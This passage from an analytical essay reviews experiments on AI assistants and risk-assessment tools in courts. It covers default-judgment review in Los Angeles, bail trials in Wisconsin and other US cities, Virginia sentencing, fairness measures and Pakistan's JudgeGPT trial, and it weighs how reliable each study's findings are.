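| Every sale of the debt proven | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% | No defects |
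| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% | No defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% | 11 and 17 of 18 |

The time savings fit the argument about checking. They were largest for four requirements where the evidence may be spread over many pages, so finding a fact takes much longer than confirming it. For two others, the savings were too small to rule out chance. Proof of the debtor's agreement is usually in one place, and tracing a debt through several sales takes reasoning as well as searching.

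On six of the seven requirements, the students and the assistant together were more accurate than either alone, a result called complementarity. But their lead over the assistant alone was only one to three points and was not statistically significant. On the remaining requirement, whether the amount requested matches the complaint, the assistant did better by itself.

Overall accuracy counts missed defects and false alarms equally, but a missed defect harms a defendant who isn't there to object, while a false alarm mainly takes up the debt buyer's time. On the five requirements where defects occurred, the published rates imply that unaided students missed 22 of 89 defects and raised about 128 false alarms. Students with the assistant missed 14 and raised about 70, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

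On the debtor's address, accuracy rose by seven points, yet the students caught one defect fewer with the assistant than without it. In the earlier draft, they caught two fewer on the address and one fewer on the write-off balance. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the amount requested, accuracy hardly changed, but with the assistant the students caught six more defects and raised about five more false alarms. The extra false alarms are probably worth it for defendants, because a missed defect in the amount means a judgment for too much money.

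A court that refuses almost nothing raises few false alarms, so it would gain little from reducing them, which is the larger part of this benefit. Its improvement in catching defects might be greater than the students', because it misses more defects to begin with.

The team also tested the assistant for bias by changing the defendants' names. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, using names that suggested a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. But the test did not vary addresses or spending records, which can also hint at a person's race. It also did not examine whether people using the assistant might trust its advice more for some defendants than for others.

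### How far the experiment applies to a court

The students were new to this work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, rather than the four that staff get, and an explicit checklist that the court's standard procedure lacks. The extra time and the checklist probably helped the unaided students, so the assistant might make a bigger difference to the accuracy of hurried staff. But staff with only four minutes might use all four with or without the assistant, in which case it would save no time.

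Each student used the assistant in a single four-hour session, which included the training. After several months, staff might learn where it tends to make mistakes, or they might stop checking its output. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court that could show which happens. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

A bigger gap is that no group received the recommendations without the citations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the citations and how much from having a fairly accurate answer on the screen. A student who copied the assistant's answers would have been right about 93% of the time, nearly as often as the students who used it. Those students weren't just copying, though, because they corrected most of its mistakes.

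### Citations, passages and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what citations add. In the study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. The study varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

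| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. With both, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as they did with neither. The Default Assistant also combines explanations and sources, so a court may want to test a version that shows only the quotes. Agreement with wrong answers was so high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

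Many people never look at the sources they are given. In the same experiment, 189 of 308 participants didn't open a single one. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time, and were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. The Default Assistant reduces this problem by printing the quote, although the reader still has to open the page to see the quote in context.

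*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to help people check facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One third of the 162 participants could read the whole article and took 45.8 seconds per fact. Another third saw the three most relevant paragraphs and took 33.0 seconds, and the rest saw an AI-written explanation of the answer and took 25.4 seconds.

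The explanations were the quickest to use but also the most misleading. People who saw them accepted 86.5% of the facts, although only about 70% were right. The published averages imply that they accepted roughly 60% of the wrong ones, compared with 26% for people with the whole article and 19% for those with the paragraphs. The explanations were misleading partly because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. When an answer combined facts from different parts of the article, people seemed to judge it less well from the paragraphs than from the full text, although that difference was not statistically significant. A court could show the retrieved paragraphs first and keep the whole document one click away.

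### Highlighting and summaries

A system can also mark up the document and leave the reader to find the answer. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 American law students to read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. Students were given a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time by about 30%, from 1,338 seconds to 941, while the summary alone saved no time. Students with both were faster than those with neither but seemed to be slower than those with only highlighting. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

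The summaries may have failed because one sentence is too short to hold the details needed to answer the questions. The same model produced the highlighting as a by-product, with darker shading for words that had more influence on the summary. With the highlighting, students still worked from the original text and could see each marked passage in context.

The experiment provides little evidence about errors because the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish. The data are from early 2022, and a current model could write a longer and more useful summary. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legal editors checked AI summaries against the complaints. The same kind of shading reduced their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document. Marking the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time, though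 it sounds just as sensible, so a court should test a design before paying for it.

### Explaining a system's bias

Some explanations describe the system in general rather than the case at hand. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to decide whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners based on real records. The participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations, half of which were wrong, and generated the charts at random.

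Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a chart of a system's general bias doesn't help anyone check a particular recommendation. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias either, and participants found the software harder to use with them.

The main reported benefit was fairness, but chance alone could have produced it. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and White prisoners was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts as well. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and gaps measured on fewer decisions are larger by chance. Someone who treated both groups alike and was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. That decline is similar to the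 reported one, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the study that the unequal numbers would not matter. Courts should wait for a study with equal numbers of decisions in each condition before relying on such charts.

### The hours a court would need

The Los Angeles court spends 2,000 hours a year reviewing 30,000 requests, at four minutes each. The research assistants who audited the cases needed about 14 minutes per case. Reviewing every request that carefully would take 7,000 hours a year, and a 26% time saving would still leave about 5,200, more than two and a half times the current total. The same percentage saving on the current four-minute reviews would free about 520 hours, but the court would still approve nearly every request.

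The students' times suggest something in between. The assistant saved them 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%, which implies that they took about 49 seconds without it and 37 with it. Checking all seven requirements would then take roughly 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 with it, or 2,900 and 2,100 hours for 30,000 requests. If the court's staff worked as the students did, a review that catches 75 of 89 defects would take only slightly more time than the court spends today.

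## Testing whether judges decide better with the system

In the Los Angeles experiment, reviewers could read each file and determine whether the debt buyer had proved its claim. They couldn't check a bail decision this way, because the judge is predicting whether the defendant will come back to court, and the outcome isn't known until months later. Researchers have used that later conduct to test whether risk assessment tools predict well, whether they predict better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have one.

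### How well the tools predict

The simplest measure, the share of predictions that come true, is misleading when the outcome is rare. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, recorded a new violent crime in about 6% of bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool that never predicted violence would have been right about 94% of the time, but it would not have helped the judge distinguish high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. The AUC doesn't have this problem because it measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which the larger studies found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75, so the weakest tools did little better than chance.

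A tool can rank defendants perfectly by risk and still report a 10% risk as 40%, which might lead a judge to jail far too many people. A tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it rates at 10% go on to reoffend, but very few validation studies check calibration. A tool may also work worse in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates the risk of missing court from 1 to 6. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that people with high and low scores in Dane County missed court at surprisingly similar rates.

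### The defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them reoffend. The other 30 stay in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have reoffended. If the court had released all 100, anywhere from 14 to 44 might have reoffended. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

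The 20% rate among the released defendants can be applied to the others only if the judge learned nothing useful in the courtroom. In that case, it adds 6 and makes the total 20. If the judge jailed people because of real warning signs that weren't in the record, they were riskier than their records suggest, and the true total is higher. The same problem affects any comparison with a tool. If the tool would have released 10 of the 30 jailed defendants, nobody can know how many of those 10 would have reoffended.

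Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which gives researchers one way around this problem. Strict and lenient judges in these courts see similar defendants, so the outcomes of those released by lenient judges show what would have happened if strict judges had released some of the people they jailed.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains another way, which uses a randomised trial. A judge can err by releasing someone who reoffends or by jailing someone who would not have. Let *N* be the number of people in a group who would not reoffend if released. If the judge releases *S* of them, the number jailed needlessly is *N* − *S*. Nobody knows *N*, but if cases are randomly assigned to come with the tool's advice, *N* is the same on average with and without the advice, so it cancels out when the two groups are compared.

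For example, without advice a judge might release 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 reoffend and 56 do not. With advice, the judge might release 72 of a similar 100, of whom 13 reoffend and 59 do not. The advice would then have prevented one bad release and three needless detentions, or four errors per 100 cases, even though the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

### Judges against a simulated rival

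In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the study that did most to raise hopes for these tools. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, the simulation suggested that by following the model, the city could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Racial disparities would also have fallen.

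The study also found that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than only the next riskiest. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it reproduced their habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

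Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted to achieve. He found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes clearly improved on the judges alone, but whether replacing every decision was better depended on how bad one considers jailing people compared with crime.

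These gains are simulated, and no judge in the study saw the model's predictions. The simulation tests whether a good algorithm can predict better than judges, but it can't show how judges would respond to the algorithm's advice.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran the first randomised trial in a real court of whether judges decide better with the system. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

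Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 people. The judge's decision matched the system's recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not, so the advice changed only about one decision in eighteen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a figure of 70% for judges who saw the advice, but that is the rate for cases where the judge did not see it.

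Imai and colleagues published the counts needed to apply the method above to the actual trial. The table gives each figure as a share of all cases in its group.

| Outcome | Signature bond, and it happened: without and with advice | Signature bond, and it did not happen: without and with advice | Change in total errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 23.1% and 23.3% | 51.6% and 51.1% | +0.8 |
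| New crime | 22.4% and 21.3% | 52.4% and 53.1% | −1.7 |
| New violent crime | 3.8% and 4.6% | 70.9% and 69.7% | +2.0 |

The changes go in different directions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found none that was statistically significant after adjusting for the defendants' characteristics. Without that adjustment, the margin of error for new crimes is about seven percentage points either way. The interim data therefore rule out a very large effect on bail decisions, but not a moderate benefit or harm.

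The tool would have done worse on its own. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, and the tool's extra recommendations included many people who would have behaved well without it. How much that matters depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. For missed court dates, the data support the judge's decisions over the tool's if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, they support the judge's decisions even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the data did not support the tool's recommendations over the judge's decisions at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

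Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to a language model, Llama 3, which was harsher than the judge too. Llama 3 is an old model, and it didn't have the police officer's account that the judge had read, so a current model with the full file might do better. They also looked for the cases in which the PSA's advice would help the judge most. The best rule they found for preventing new crimes was to show the advice only when all the risk scores were high, which reduced errors by about one percentage point.

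### Why the trial found so little

Danser and colleagues reported on the full trial after a two-year follow-up. The advice changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool's advice was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants in the group with advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

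One likely reason is that the tool distinguished poorly between high and low risks in Dane County. Another is that bail itself had little effect. Danser and colleagues estimate that the type of bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. On that estimate, even a perfect forecast could hardly have reduced crime much.

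This also exposes a weakness in the error count. If a judge imposes cash bail on someone who pays it and then reoffends, Ben-Michael and colleagues count the decision as correct, because the person would have reoffended on a signature bond too. The judge correctly forecast the reoffending but did not prevent it. To reduce crime, a court needs to know which conditions of release change people's behaviour.

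Elsewhere, courts have changed other policies along with the tool. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA and related policies, without a rise in missed court dates or new charges. That is a good result, but it can't be credited to the PSA alone. The county had already been using another risk assessment tool, so the new policies may account for most of the improvement.

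### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Sentencing is harder to study than bail because judges may properly pursue several aims at once. Virginia, however, adopted a risk assessment tool specifically to imprison fewer nonviolent criminals. According to *Assessing Risk*, the state had abolished parole in 1994 and expected longer prison stays for violent criminals to overwhelm its budget. The tool recommended alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent criminals with low scores.

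Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off, so that they were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The judges clearly paid attention to the recommendations, although they followed fewer than half of those to keep an offender out of jail or prison.

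Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders covered by the tool with offenders it didn't cover, before and after its introduction. Judges had shifted punishment from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders, but total incarceration for nonviolent crimes stayed the same, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac conclude in the published version of the study (2024) that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences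 for the young.

A researcher who measures only reoffending would count many of these overrides as mistakes, even if the judge made them because a 19-year-old seemed less blameworthy than a 40-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier bail studies exaggerated judges' prediction errors in the same way, because judges may be reluctant to jail teenagers even where the law tells them to consider only risk.

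The tool for sex offenders was meant only to let judges give longer sentences to high-risk offenders, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if an offender they treated leniently committed another crime. Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found something similar in bail decisions, where a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright also attributes this to the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. If that is right, a tool can affect decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

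### Which judges override well

An average may not show large differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge may override a tool because the judge is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate that from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved. This required estimating how people the judges had jailed would have behaved if released. Suppose judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group see 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who release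 90% see 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14% for the whole group. The method assumes that this trend continues, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extrapolation was usually short. Without the random assignment of cases to judges, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool would have done alone. On average, the rate of missed court dates or new arrests among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than it would have been under the tool. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But 10% of the judges beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

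The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also too suspicious of defendants with an address in another state, which predicts little. They became more likely to jail low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

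These findings seem to contradict the Wisconsin trial, in which the judge did better than the tool. This is partly because the studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with its own cut-off, which was too harsh, whereas Angelova and colleagues tested only how well their city's tool ranked defendants. The tools also differed, and Dane County's ranked defendants poorly. A court could therefore have a tool with a useful ranking and a bad cut-off, and replacing the cut-off would be easier than replacing the tool.

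The judges' working conditions also matter. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, a video call of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. Judges who hold full hearings before deciding may do better, although they will also form more irrelevant impressions.

More recent evidence from Harris County, Texas, where magistrates hear from a prosecutor and a public defender, shows both effects. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that no simple rule based on court data could explain between 2% and 33% of the decisions made by 21 magistrates, depending on the magistrate. In a sample checked by hand, every such decision involved a data error, charges in another county or a detail missing from the database, so the magistrates had often noticed something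 real about the case.

But the magistrates also applied very different rules from one another. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The 55% figure probably comes from an unusual selection of cases, because two magistrates who each refused release at random, at the county's average rate of 82.5%, would agree 71% of the time. The gap between 76% and 55% is still informative. Manchanda and colleagues had no data on what defendants did afterwards, so they could not tell whose rules were better.

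### Human–AI pairs outside the courts

Like judges, people doing other kinds of task often fail to combine well with an algorithm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

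One explanation is that people need some skill at the task to know when to reject advice. The mid-Atlantic judges fit this explanation, since the tool usually ranked defendants better than they did and their overrides made the results worse. The Wisconsin judge fits it less well, because he or she outperformed the tool but gained nothing measurable from it. The Los Angeles default judgments are a partial exception in the other direction, because students using the more accurate assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone on all but one requirement. But the students could check the assistant's quotes against the file, which isn't possible with a forecast.

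Requiring judges with the system to do better than both judges alone and the system alone is also stricter than most courts need. If the law doesn't let a machine decide, a court can only choose between judges with the system and judges without it. Judges with the system can then be the best legal option even if the system alone would do better.

### How a trial can change the judge

Researchers normally assume that showing a judge the score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later cases. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that this is unlikely, because judges try to be consistent. In the Wisconsin data they examined, a single judge saw the score in about half of the cases. Such a judge might ignore the score to avoid treating the two halves differently, or might learn from the printouts which facts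 matter and apply that to cases without a printout. Either habit would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

Raji and Liu model three ways in which the design of a trial could affect a judge's willingness to follow advice. The judge may follow it more after seeing it in a larger share of cases, less if too many defendants come with a high-risk warning (because a court can act on only so many), and less after seeing it fail. In the simplest version of the first model, a judge ignores the advice until it appears in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides the advice in half the cases will show no effect, but the judge will follow every recommendation if the court then introduces it in all cases.

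These are assumptions about how judges behave, and Raji and Liu tested them with simulations based on the Wisconsin data rather than by observing judges. The simulations do show that a score with no effect when judges see it in half the cases may still have an effect when they see it in every case. A better trial would randomise judges as well as cases, for example by showing the score to some judges in a quarter of their cases, to others in three-quarters and to others in all of them. It would need a court with many judges, or several courts working together, and should run long enough to catch changes like the declining use in Virginia.

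### Fairness between groups

A tool can improve decisions on average while making them worse for one group. The earlier example had two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second, and equal error rates made a flag less reliable in the second group. Suppose the designers instead make flags equally reliable, so that in both groups the tool flags 80% of future reoffenders and 80% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly, and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 20%. In the second it flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly, and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend, or 5%. People who would not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

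This follows from the difference in reoffending rates. If *r* is the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches and *q* the share of its flags that are right, the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is:

w = c × (1 − q)/q × r/(1 − r)

If *c* and *q* are the same in both groups, *w* must be higher in the group with the higher *r*, unless every flag is right. Researchers call equal *q* "predictive parity", and equal *c* and *w* "equalised odds".

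A judge needs predictive parity so that a flag means the same thing for every defendant, but a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares more about *w*, the risk of a false flag. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies which found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of the studies found worse prediction for defendants of colour. The review relied on predictive parity, and a test of equalised odds might have produced a different result.

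A court can't check *w* by looking only at released defendants, because some of the harmless people are in jail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that these selective labels make discrimination, as well as accuracy, harder to measure. The recorded reoffending rates may also be wrong. If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch all the reoffenders in one group and only two-fifths in the other, the records will show rates of 50% and 20%. The tool will then treat a difference in policing as a difference in risk.

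Removing a sensitive characteristic from the inputs doesn't guarantee fairness either. The PSA does not use race, but it uses age, and Black defendants in the United States are younger on average than White ones. Leaving out sex can harm women. They reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that treats both alike will overstate women's risk.

Even a fair tool can have unfair results if judges follow it selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a tool that Kentucky introduced partly to reduce the use of bail. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones, so racial disparities grew and releases did not increase overall. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities did not change statewide but grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. A court therefore has to measure whether the tool's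 scores are fair, and also how fair its judges' final decisions are with and without the tool.

### If the system alone does best

Suppose a judge makes 30 errors per 100 cases, the judge and the system together make 25, and the system alone makes 20. If the law requires a judge, the court should use the system, because it prevents five errors. Keeping the judge still leads to five more errors than using the system alone. Anyone who defends keeping the judge therefore needs reasons other than accuracy, such as accountability, that they consider worth five extra errors per 100 cases. If the judge and the system together made 35 errors, the court would do better to have judges decide without the system.

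The judges in the mid-Atlantic study released about 31,000 defendants in three and a half years, so an extra 2.4 percentage points means about 750 more people who missed court or were arrested again. Alternatively, the court could probably have released more people with no increase in misconduct. On accuracy alone, this is a serious argument for letting the tool decide. The failings of human judges make it stronger, since a defendant in Harris County whose release depends on which magistrate is on duty doesn't benefit much from having a human decide.

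There are also two accuracy arguments for keeping the judge. First, whether the judge or the tool does better varies from place to place. In Wisconsin the judge did better, and the court could not have known this before the two were compared in a trial. Second, someone has to notice when the record is wrong. If a defendant's file includes another person's conviction, a tool will score it like any other, and Manchanda and colleagues found that such data errors were far from rare.

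Full automation would also make the tool's mistakes harder to find. Researchers can estimate what jailed defendants would have done because judges disagree, and some release people whom others jail. If a tool with a fixed cut-off decided every case, nobody above the cut-off would go free, and the court could not discover that some of them were harmless. It could release a few at random, but if one of those defendants committed a serious crime, it would have to explain the random release to the victims.

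A court would get the most accurate decisions by letting only the best judges override the tool, if it could identify them. Angelova and colleagues estimated that about 10% of judges beat the tool, but their results for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones. A court could instead allow overrides only for facts that the tool lacks, such as a defendant's illness or lack of money. That would stop judges from reweighing the criminal record, but the weaker judges went wrong mainly in how they used information outside the tool. The court would therefore also have to teach judges which of those facts are predictive, and test whether the training worked.

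### Cases with no later outcome

Bail is unusual because researchers can test a decision against what the defendant does later. They have no such test for the builder's claim, or for most other contract disputes, custody cases and findings about who told the truth.

Appeals are a flawed substitute because they have their own selective labels problem. Suppose a court issues 1,000 judgments, the losing parties appeal 50, and the higher court reverses 10. Even if the higher court is always right, the number of wrong judgments could be anywhere from 10 to 960, because no higher court reviewed the other 950. People also appeal for reasons that have little to do with error, such as how much money is at stake and whether they can afford a lawyer. If an AI system made judgments sound more convincing, fewer people might appeal, and the court could mistake that for better judging.

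A more reliable method is to have several experienced judges decide a random sample of cases again, without knowing the original result, and compare their answers with decisions made with and without the system. The Los Angeles team did something similar when it had three reviewers check each file. This works well where the law gives a definite answer. In harder cases the reviewers will disagree, and a court should find out how often before it uses their answers as a standard. If two experienced judges agree on only 70% of cases, a system that matches one of them 70% of the time may be as good as another judge, or it may have learned that judge's mistakes.

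## Testing whether the court gets through more cases

Courts usually adopt AI systems to reduce delay, so they also need to know whether the systems help close more cases. This looks easier to measure than the quality of decisions, because courts already count closed cases. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues ran a randomised trial of JudgeGPT with about half of the country's trial judges.

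### The JudgeGPT trial

JudgeGPT is a retrieval-augmented chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword. Its footnotes, which the judge can open, cite the passages it finds.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts to three groups. The last column shows how much more the judges used JudgeGPT than the control group, which had no access.

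| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra use per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 logins, 212 prompts |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 logins, 25 prompts |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | None |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered legal search tools, machine learning and AI bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT. The control group took it too, so that attending a course would not by itself explain any difference between the groups.

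Targeted training led judges to use the tool much more than general training did. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those with general training. The gap in the table is wider partly because many judges in the targeted group had the tool for almost a year longer.

General legal questions made up about 40% of the average judge's use, followed by improving existing text at 17% and writing new text at 15%. Targeted training shifted use away from general legal questions and towards improving text and summarising, which are easier to check. A judge can check a grammar edit against the original draft, but has to research the law to check an answer about whether a plaintiff must appear in person.

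About a fifth of prompts asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the decision with little guidance. One judge asked it whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. If the judge simply adopted the answer, the judge would be delegating the bail decision to JudgeGPT.

### From judges to districts

Pakistan publishes the number of closed cases for each district but not for each judge, so Mehmood and colleagues had to turn an experiment on judges into a comparison of districts. For each district, they calculated the share of judges in the first wave of targeted training, in March and April 2024, by dividing their number by the number of judges working there in 2023. They compared how closures changed in 2024 in districts with higher and lower shares, adjusting for lasting differences between districts, national changes from year to year, and staffing.

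The result was:

extra cases closed per year = 9,239 × share of judges trained

Across districts, the median share of judges with the training was 20%. At that share, the formula gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the 29,200 that an average district closed in a year. With 6.7% of judges trained, it gives about 616 extra cases.

The researchers also estimated the value of the gain. An average district has about 20 judges, so the formula implies 462 extra cases a year for each trained judge, or 38.5 a month. A typical judge closes 115 cases a month, so this is an increase of a third. At that rate, eight judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it. The court would save two salaries of $12,323 a year and pay $624 to run the tool, a net return of about $38.50 for every dollar spent. If the tool cost three times as much to run, the return would still be $11.80.

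No court cut any judges, so nobody has saved this money yet. The calculation also leaves out the labour needed to build, maintain and support JudgeGPT, and the cost of training judges, who used it much less without the training.

### How reliable is the 6.3%?

The 6.3% estimate comes from comparing districts by their share of first-wave judges. It does not use the control group, whose judges, like those with general training, took their courses in early 2025, after the case data ended. Chance helped determine which volunteers joined the first wave, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district with many keen judges might have closed more cases anyway. However, the researchers found no significant differences before the trial between districts with higher and lower shares of first-wave judges, and the estimate stayed positive whichever region they left out.

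Pakistan's courts also closed unusually many cases in 2024. The total rose 50%, from 3.3 million in 2023 to nearly 5 million, and criminal closures alone rose 82%. JudgeGPT can't explain most of this increase, because even at 462 extra cases each, the 487 judges in the first wave would account for only about 225,000 of the extra 1.65 million. If the main cause was stronger in districts with many trained judges, the comparison would wrongly credit JudgeGPT with part of its effect. When the researchers analysed the two types of case separately, criminal cases made up about 85% of the extra closures.

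Another warning sign is that the published summary statistics list the share of judges as having an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, when a share can't exceed 1. This could be a labelling mistake, but if the main calculation used the same values, a few districts could dominate the result, and the figure of 1,848 would not be meaningful.

The researchers also tried using the number of trained judges instead of their share. This estimate was much less certain, since its 95% confidence interval included zero, and it was too large to be believable. If it were right, doubling the number of trained judges in a district would add about 15,000 closures a year. The average district had about four trained judges, so each additional one would account for nearly 4,000 closures, while a typical judge closes about 1,400 cases. The most likely explanation is that large districts had more trained judges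 and also saw the biggest increases in 2024.

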